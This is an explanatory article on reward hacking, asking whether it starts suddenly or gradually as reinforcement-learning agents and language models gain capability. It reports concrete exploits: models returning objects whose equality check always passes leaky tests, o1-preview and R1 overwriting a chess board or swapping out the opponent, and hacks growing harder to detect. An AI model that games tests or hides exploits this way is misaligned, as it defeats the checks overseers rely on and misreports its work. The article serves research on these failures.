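# Phase Transitions in Reward Hacking as Reinforcement-Learning Agents Gain Capability

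## Proxy rewards, exploits and four ways to measure a sudden change

Reward hacking is a failure in reinforcement learning in which an AI system scores highly on the measure it is trained on but fails at the task its designers wanted done. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is also a policy, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces.

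Designers can rarely express what they want as a number that a computer can check while the agent acts. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this too rarely to learn from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's running score instead. A substitute like this is called a proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want. Training does not use it, so researchers who study reward hacking have to measure it separately.

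OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People understand that the goal is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the points, expecting a high score to go with a good finish. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, drove the wrong way and did not finish the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

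The points were the proxy reward, and finishing the race was the true one. Circling the lagoon was an exploit, a particular way of gaining proxy reward without doing the intended task. The honest solution would have been to race round the course. Dharna and colleagues add that the scoring rule alone does not explain the outcome. The same rule would probably not have taught the agent to circle forever if the targets had been laid out differently or if there had been no lagoon.

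### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes, a program called the verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The weakness is that a wrong answer can pass. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with leaky tests. One exploit the models learned was to return an object whose equality check always returns true. If a test checks whether the output equals the sorted list, that object passes without any sorting.

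Moya and colleagues write the average reward as g + h, where g is the probability that the model gives a correct answer and h is the probability that it gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Training increases the sum regardless of how it is split between g and h. A model with 60 percent correct answers and no hacks gets the same average reward as one with 10 percent correct answers and 50 percent hacks.

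They also proved that no monitor using only the training record can tell whether every accepted answer is right or many are wrong, because the run's prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients follow the same distribution in both cases. The proof does not apply to a monitor with outside knowledge, such as a person who reads the code. Experiments on reward hacking therefore need a second measurement, usually hidden tests or a log of what the agent did, and their results are only as reliable as that measurement.

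### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its total true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

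Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while leaving the owner worse off. The robot either cleans a room or does not, which gives it eight policies. With a richer set of policies, this proxy is no longer safe.

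Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random with any probabilities), two rewards are unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when one reward gives every policy the same value or when both rank all policies in the same order. A policy's value is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy gets there, with later visits counting for less. Value is therefore a linear function of these visit counts. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region of space, and from a point inside it one can take a small step in any direction. If two linear functions increase most steeply in different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other, and the policies at the two ends of that step are the pair in the definition. If the functions increase most steeply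 in the same direction, they rank all policies alike.

The same result holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best possible score, and for the set of almost deterministic policies, because both sets still have volume. It fails for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied. A finite set is a poor match for a network, because training can change the network's probabilities by any amount. The set of all policies is not a perfect match either, because a small network can represent only some of them, and Skalse and colleagues did not fully settle the case of infinite sets without volume.

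Hackability depends on two rewards, an environment and a set of possible policies. It does not depend on how large or well trained any one agent is, so a loophole in the coding tests exists for both weak and strong models. Capability, meaning how well an agent can search for strategies and carry them out, can affect whether the agent reaches the loophole. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) similarly describes an agent's optimization power as the range of policies that its size, training time, actions and observations let it search.

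The theorem cannot be used to estimate how much damage to expect. A single misordered pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if the loss is small and training is unlikely to move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues wrote that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

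Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a test which nearly every real proxy fails cannot separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. They define both reasonable proxies and hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy meets, and hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In CoastRunners, points presumably tracked progress when boats raced as people do, but not in the lagoon. This definition is more useful for experiments because it sets a level below which a fall in true reward counts as hacking. It does not predict when an agent will reach that level, and a more capable agent is also better at finding the intended solution. Theory alone therefore does not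 settle whether hacking should rise or fall with capability, let alone whether the change should be sudden.

### Four axes

Claims that hacking appears "suddenly" are claims about a curve, and the literature draws that curve along four different horizontal axes.

One way to measure a sudden change is to compare separately trained agents of different sizes. Pan and colleagues trained small and large networks on the same faulty rewards. In some cases, they found a size beyond which the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and true reward dropped sharply, which they called a phase transition. The term requires both changes to occur at a capability threshold, so a gradual decline in true reward as networks grow does not qualify.

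Another axis is the sequence of training steps within a single run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines three quantities on this axis. The hack rate at a given step is the share of the model's attempts that use an exploit. The onset is the first step at which the hack rate reaches a stated level, which is one half in this paper. The baseline frequency is the hack rate before reinforcement learning begins. The onset alone does not show whether a change was sudden, because the hack rate can reach the stated level gradually or in a single jump.

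The measured onset also depends on the threshold. Beigi and colleagues count hacking as established once its rate is at least 25 percent in two consecutive evaluations, which happened at about step 164 of their main experiment. At step 180 the rate was still only about 40 percent, so a 50 percent threshold would have put the onset later. The rate levelled off near 65 percent, so a 70 percent threshold would have given no onset. Onset figures from different studies can be compared only after checking the threshold each study used.

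A third axis is the sequence of released models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported "increasingly clear examples of reward hacking" over the preceding few months in models from several developers. This is the axis the public sees, and it is the hardest to interpret because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and training method, and testers also change the tasks they set.

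The last way is to vary the length or difficulty of the task while holding the agent fixed. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models chains of one to seven tasks, each of which needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common up to four, and then jumped at five before levelling off. Thaman calls the jump a phase transition and attributes it to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the curve for any single model is coarse, though the jump appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman uses "phase transition" more loosely than Pan and colleagues, since the models were no more capable at length five than at length four. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that the hack rate rose monotonically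 with difficulty for most of its five models and in most of its environments, which is compatible with either a sudden jump or a gradual rise.

Results on one axis do not carry over to another, and can even point in opposite directions within one dataset. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build software ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, and measured the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests that the software passed. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Yet it shrank as models became more capable, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, as a proxy for capability. The gap is a rough measure of reward hacking, because a weak model that tries honestly but fails to make the parts work together also produces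 one. This may account for some of the decrease in the gap as capability rose.

A smooth change on one axis can produce a jump on another. Suppose that four agents, each twice the size of the last, would start hacking at training steps 1,200, 1,100, 1,000 and 900, that hacking spreads fast once it starts, and that every agent trains for 1,050 steps. A chart of final hack rate against size will show a jump between the second and third agents, even though the onset moved evenly. Someone who had plotted onset against size could have predicted the jump. Conversely, if an exploit is so easy that agents of every size find it at the same point in training, each run shows a sharp rise but the chart across sizes is flat.

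The question is whether reward hacking begins abruptly once agents are capable enough to find an exploit, and whether smaller or earlier systems show warning signs. One view is that the onset is abrupt and hard to predict, because agents below the threshold do not show the behaviour that appears above it. A second view is that the visible jump is the late result of a gradual change that researchers can detect beforehand with the right measurements. A third view is that the point at which hacking takes over depends more on training conditions, such as the choice and order of tasks or the learning rate, than on capability.

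## The case for abrupt onset

The main evidence for a threshold comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent drives one or more autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car in front. The agent observes the positions and speeds of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them, and chooses how hard to accelerate. In one version, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp, and in another, the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

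The COVID environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, loosen or keep the current level of social distancing rules, of which there are five. In the glucose environment, the agent reads the blood sugar of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. The remaining environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

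Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and sorted them by the kind of mistake they contain. A misweighted proxy has the right goals in the wrong proportions. For example, a reward meant to reduce commute times and carbon emissions might penalize the hard acceleration that causes emissions too lightly. An ontological error replaces the goal with a different quantity that seems to capture the same thing, such as average speed in place of commute time. An error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

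For each of the nine proxies, they varied the width and depth of the agent's networks, which changed the number of parameters (adjustable weights) by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Each agent had two networks of equal size: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Phase transition? |
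|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty on harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No penalty for political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
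| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in larger networks for five of the nine proxies. Pan and colleagues found a phase transition for four of those five, with the proxy reward rising rapidly at the same network size. These counts do not measure how often rewards used in practice fail, because all nine proxies were faulty by design.

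### What the larger networks did

The clearest case is the highway ramp, where the proxy was average speed and the true objective was commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead of merging. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

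Some invented numbers show how mean speed and mean commute time can rise together. Suppose that nine cars each have 1,000 metres to travel, eight on the highway and one on the ramp under the agent's control. If the agent merges, all nine cars travel at 20 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds. If it blocks the ramp, the other eight travel at 25 metres per second and finish in 40 seconds, while the agent's car does not move and is still waiting when the simulation stops, say at 600 seconds. Blocking the ramp raises the mean speed from 20 to about 22.2 metres per second (8 × 25 / 9), so the agent scores higher on the proxy. It also raises the mean commute from 50 to about 102 seconds ((8 × 40 + 600) / 9).

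Whether blocking gives a higher proxy score than merging depends on the number of cars and on how well the agent can merge. With n cars on the highway, the mean speed under blocking is 25n/(n + 1) metres per second, which is above 20 only if n is greater than 4. With eight cars on the highway, an agent that merged smoothly enough to keep all nine cars above 22.2 metres per second would score higher by merging.

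In the COVID environment, the proxy counted infections and the severity of the distancing rules but ignored political consequences. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones, when few patients were in intensive care. This kept both intensive care use and the average severity of the rules low. Pan and colleagues rate this policy as worse because strict rules without visible signs of an epidemic may cause public unrest. Many people might still prefer it, so the fall in true reward depends heavily on how much weight the researchers gave to unrest.

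The glucose result raises the same difficulty. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, as a patient short of money might see it. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would offset the cost of about 4,200 units, but they found that the larger networks' treatment still cost more. This is the one proxy for which true reward fell without a transition.

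A faulty proxy can remain harmless as agents get larger. In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the game continues, which earns proxy reward for doing nothing. Pan and colleagues do not link this exploit to network size.

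### Other measures of capability

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also tried three other measures of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid they varied the length of training, using the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then true reward fell as the proxy kept rising. In traffic they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Agents with finer steps, and so more precise control, earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID environment they raised the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information. Proxy reward stayed about the same, but true reward fell slightly.

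These tests support the claim that more capable agents tend to do worse on the true reward. The evidence for a threshold is narrower, because Pan and colleagues report phase transitions only for network size. The precision and testing results show that true reward can fall while the proxy hardly moves, so a designer watching only the proxy would have no reason to worry.

Pan and colleagues found that agents hacked some proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once in the first 1 percent of training and once when the proxy reward was highest. It was positive for most proxies. It was lower in the trained agents than in the early ones, but still high. Only the proxy that used average speed on the ramp road had a negative correlation. The size of the correlation was somewhat informative about hacking, since the acceleration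 proxy had a high correlation and showed no hacking, and negatively correlated rewards produced the most.

Correlation gives limited protection because optimization can take an agent outside the situations in which the correlation held, as it did in the CoastRunners lagoon. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under their base policy, here human-like driving. For a new policy that never goes anywhere the base policy would not, they proved that

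ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here ΔT and ΔP are the changes in true and proxy reward from the base policy to the new one, and σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions have shifted from the base policy's. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward only when the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term.

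For example, suppose that r = 0.8, so √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and that human-like drivers spend 1 percent of their time in some situation. If a new policy spends 2 percent of its time there and otherwise drives as before, χ² is about 0.01, and a proxy gain of 0.06 standard deviations guarantees an improvement. If the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24, and the proxy must rise by about three standard deviations for the same guarantee. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the average speed of ordinary traffic gives almost no assurance about a policy that does.

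### How gradual improvement can produce a jump

True reward can fall suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Suppose an agent can either merge or block the ramp, and larger networks do both slightly better. A small network that tries to block might let its car creep forward and disturb the traffic, while a larger one holds it still. Training favours whichever strategy earns more proxy reward, so trained agents merge up to the network size at which blocking starts to earn more, and block beyond it. Below that size, their behaviour gives no sign that the proxy reward available from blocking is rising.

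The following numbers are invented, and extend the example of nine cars.

| Network size | Mean speed if merging (m/s) | Mean speed if blocking (m/s) | Strategy after training | Mean commute (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 15.0 | Merge | 53 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 18.0 | Merge | 51 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 21.0 | Block | 104 |
| 64 | 20.4 | 22.2 | Block | 102 |

A researcher who tested only sizes 1 and 4 would have seen average speed rise and commutes shorten, and would have predicted a commute of about 50 seconds at size 16, half the actual figure.

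An agent that merges on half of its runs and blocks on the other half gets the average of the two strategies' proxy scores. Unless the scores are tied, that average is lower than the better strategy's score, so the agent switches completely from one strategy to the other. Training usually keeps some randomness in the agent's choices, which makes the switch slightly less abrupt.

This account predicts a jump in true reward but not in proxy reward, because the two strategies earn the same proxy reward at the moment one overtakes the other. Pan and colleagues report that proxy reward also rose rapidly at the transition, which suggests that blocking would already have earned much more than merging before any agent adopted it. Training changes a policy in small steps, and the policies between merging and blocking may earn less than either. For instance, a car that crawls onto the highway slows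 everyone behind it. An agent could therefore keep merging long after blocking would have earned more proxy reward, until a larger network or a lucky run got past the bad intermediate strategies.

Results from Laidlaw and colleagues show a similar switch, though they varied the weight of a penalty rather than capability. They trained traffic agents on average speed minus a penalty for situations or actions that are rare in human-like driving. With a penalty weight of 0.00005, the median true reward over five runs was about −53,400. Doubling the weight raised it to −1,250, better than the human-like policy's −2,280. The runs at the lower weight varied so widely that at least one probably avoided the exploit, as one would expect near a switching point.

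The same kind of penalty had a gradual effect in their glucose environment, where the proxy favoured saving money on insulin and the true reward was the patient's health. Median true reward improved from about −498,000 to −364,000, −182,000, −101,000 and −62,000 as the penalty's weight rose twentyfold. Small changes in insulin dose have small effects on the patient, so an agent can move gradually from good treatment to bad, whereas partly blocking a ramp is no use to it. Pan and colleagues also found a transition on the ramp and none in the glucose environment, although their glucose proxy had the opposite fault. Whether hacking starts abruptly may therefore depend on whether strategies between the honest solution and the exploit are also rewarded.

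### Extrapolation and language models

Pan and colleagues concluded that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems". Researchers had begun to forecast the abilities of large models by extending trends from smaller ones, partly to avoid unpleasant surprises. Pan and colleagues supported that work, but in their experiments, agents below a capability threshold gave little warning of how those above it would behave. They recommended better methods for looking inside networks, to identify new behaviours before they dominate, and proposed a benchmark for detecting misbehaving policies. They also advised researchers to expect more surprises, since phase transitions are common throughout science.

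*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, makes a version of the argument for language models. The post argues that agents mostly found earlier reward hacks by accident while trying actions at random, and that these hacks were either simple or slow to learn, while newer models often reason about how a task is scored and then set out to cheat. When Palisade, an AI safety group, asked models to win a chess game against a powerful chess program, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy program or overwrote the board with a winning position.

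To do this, a model has to find the files that run the game, work out which ones decide the result, and change them without breaking anything. The post argues that many such hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try them. The rate of difficult hacks should therefore rise once models can carry them out. The post considers it an open question how the rate changes as models improve further.

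This threshold differs from the one on the ramp, because a small traffic network could probably have stopped its car, whereas an older language model could not have rewritten the chess program. The switching account covers both cases, since an exploit that always fails earns no reward and cannot overtake the honest solution. It also suggests that hacking need not keep rising, because more capable models solve more tasks honestly and have less to gain by cheating.

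Researchers at OpenAI described a similar pattern in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). They expected more capable agents to be better able to find complex exploits, and reported, as anecdotal evidence, that their own agents' hacks had become more complex and harder to detect as they scaled up reinforcement learning. This evidence cannot separate the effects of ability and experience, because a longer run gives a model both more skill and more opportunities to earn reward by cheating. The 2025 post lists heavier reinforcement learning as a separate explanation for the rise in hacking, and suggests comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

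### Weak points in the evidence

Later work confirms that agents hack the rewards in these environments, but does not test for thresholds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on faulty proxies in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, with five runs of each. The agents' median true reward was lower than a baseline policy's in all three. In traffic it was about −57,400, against −2,280 for the human-like policy. In the COVID environment it was −29.6, against −12.3 for a policy based partly on what governments had done. In the glucose environment it was −599,000, against −72,600 for the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size in each environment and chose the training settings so that hacking would occur.

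The networks in the original experiments were small. For their detection benchmark, Pan and colleagues picked a trusted policy for each proxy, a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably. The trusted network for the speed proxy on the ramp had a single hidden layer of four units, and the one for COVID had two layers of sixteen. Transitions at this scale show that thresholds can exist, but not whether a language model with billions of parameters would have one, or where it would be.

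Pan and colleagues also identified the transitions by eye. They drew a line on each plot where true reward seemed to fall suddenly, without a numerical rule for steepness. How steep a curve looks depends partly on the quantity plotted. The evidence for a transition is stronger for the speed and COVID proxies, because Pan and colleagues describe a change in the agent's behavior as well as its score.

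The paper's results for the acceleration proxy may be inconsistent. In the summary of the nine proxies, the acceleration proxy caused no fall in true reward, but the detection benchmark labels as "problematic" 7 of the 10 policies listed for a misweighted proxy on the ramp road. That is probably the acceleration proxy, because the other misweighted traffic proxy concerns lane changes, which fit the narrowing road, and the benchmark lists that road separately.

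Both results could be right. One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, so "problematic" may only mean worse than the rest. The trusted network for this proxy, with two layers of 96 units, was also the largest of the five trusted networks, so the low scores may have come from small networks that drove badly rather than from hacking. If the proxy did cause hacking, six of the nine proxies would be harmful.

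The classification also depends on the measure of capability. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but it reduced true reward when agents trained for longer. A "no" in the table above therefore means only that the proxy did no harm over the range of network sizes tested. A larger network or a longer run might still have hacked it.

The most important gap is that Pan and colleagues do not explain why stopping a car on the ramp should need a larger network. Stopping looks easier to represent than merging, since a network can stop a car by giving the same braking command whatever it observes, while merging requires a response to the positions and speeds of other cars. Stopping a car should also raise average speed by the same amount whatever the size of the network. If larger networks merge better, they should have less reason to block the ramp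 than small ones.

This makes it more likely that small networks could have increased their reward by blocking the ramp but did not discover this. One possible reason is that the critic grew along with the actor. Braking slows the agent's own car at once, and the benefit comes later, when the highway cars no longer have to slow down. A small critic may estimate that delayed benefit too poorly for the actor to learn from it. Varying the sizes of the two networks separately would test this. A simpler check would be to program a car to stop on the ramp and compare the resulting average speed with what the small networks achieved by merging. If stopping produced a higher average speed, the small networks could have gained from the exploit, and the transition marks the size at which training began to find it.

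## The case that the change is gradual underneath

The best evidence that reward hacking grows smoothly comes from language models trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, and a language model trained against it for long enough begins to exploit its errors. The language model's scores then keep rising while its responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

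### How true reward declines

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They defined this "gold" model's scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. Each smaller model then served as the proxy reward for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

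They optimized against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to each prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they plotted the gain in true reward, R, against d, the distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. (The distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different responses have shifted.) These curves fitted the results:

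Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much true reward the optimization gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both curves rise, flatten and fall without any jumps. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a policy slightly past the peak is only slightly worse than one at the peak.

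Gao and colleagues tested whether their smooth curves could be extended beyond the original data. They chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, then raised n to 60,000, which increased the divergence from about 6 to about 10 units. The formula still predicted the true reward accurately. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the peak true reward for proxies of different sizes. In reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the curve also roughly describes a single run.

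The size of the proxy measures its quality, though, not the agent's capability. Gao and colleagues tested capability by comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger one to overoptimize substantially faster. It started with better responses and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between its proxy and true scores. On this evidence, a fivefold increase in policy size does not make hacking start earlier.

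Later work has mostly confirmed the smooth curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the smooth rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached was linear in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. All the responses came from one fixed language model, so the study did not test whether training a policy, or using a larger one, would change the result.

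The finding on policy size has held up less well. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, relied on it when they studied a single policy size over four rounds of retraining the reward model, during which overoptimization shrank but did not disappear. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge as the proxy reward and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the true reward. When the proxy judge reasoned before giving its verdict, true reward peaked near the end of the run of about 460 steps for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion policy and around step 130 for the 8-billion policy. When the proxy judge answered without reasoning, larger policies did better and showed no early decline.

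This conflicts with the earlier result, and the choice of axis does not explain why. Gao and colleagues' larger policy had moved a shorter distance after the same number of steps, so it should have peaked later in steps, but Raychev and colleagues' larger policies peaked sooner. The training method and the kind of judge also differed, and Raychev and colleagues do not identify the cause. Their results still change gradually with policy size, since the decline starts progressively earlier as policies grow. If they had stopped all four runs at step 200, only the largest policy would have been past its peak, which could have looked like a threshold between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

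These experiments also use proxies that favour smooth change. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers gives slightly more reward for each small increase in length, so a policy can drift from helpful to padded answers in small steps, whereas half-blocking a ramp with a car brings no extra reward. Averages can also hide sharp changes. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 percent of the stories shared the same opening line at the point where the larger judge rated the policy highest. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that such manipulation might bring "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper".

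Their data also contain a threshold at about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than that and improved steadily after it. This threshold is in the quality of the proxy, and it may be specific to the set-up, because Aouad and colleagues' smooth fit starts at 600 comparisons.

### All-or-nothing scores

The other argument for gradual change is about how researchers score models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many such jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose a model must produce L tokens (the pieces of text it writes one at a time) and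 earns credit only if all are right. If it independently gets each one right with probability p, it earns credit with probability p to the power L. As p improves steadily, the score stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply.

Reward hacks often require several correct steps, and an exploit might need ten. For example, an agent may have to find a file, work out what it does, edit it and leave everything else working.

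| Success rate per step | Rate of completed exploits | Chance of seeing none in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | under 0.01% |

The agent improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first improvement adds half a percentage point to the hack rate and the last adds 24 points. If onset is defined as hacking in half of all attempts, it does not occur until the success rate per step reaches 93 percent. The hack rate grows fastest in relative terms at the start, rising sixfold between the first two rows, but a test of 100 attempts will probably miss this growth. Counting completed steps as well as completed exploits would show the improvement from the beginning.

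The steepness depends on the steps being independent, an assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false for tokens. If all ten steps depend on one insight, such as noticing that the test file is editable, they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the hack rate would equal the success rate per step and climb evenly from 50 to 90 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. When they added test questions, the small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, one that gives credit only for an exact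 match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

The evidence has gaps. The family had only four publicly available sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the data could not show the shape of the curve between them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps on BIG-Bench. They divided the total change in a score by the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring sizes. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 85/10, or 8.5, which is below the cutoff even though most people would call the last step a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues did not study reward hacking, and they wrote that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

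### Jumps that remain under a continuous measure

Mean commute time is continuous, but it still jumped in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment when larger networks blocked the ramp. Rescoring the same runs would not remove that jump, because the cars were behaving differently.

The underlying change may still be gradual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, while a benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a cutoff. The ramp example fits this description, except that training, not the researcher, applies the cutoff. In the invented figures given earlier, the advantage of blocking over merging in mean speed goes from −4.0 to −1.5, +1.0 and +1.8 metres per second as the network grows. This change is fairly even, but a finer measure of behaviour would not reveal it, because the agent keeps merging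 until the advantage passes zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, likewise notes that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. Behavioural tests partway through training therefore give limited assurance about the finished model.

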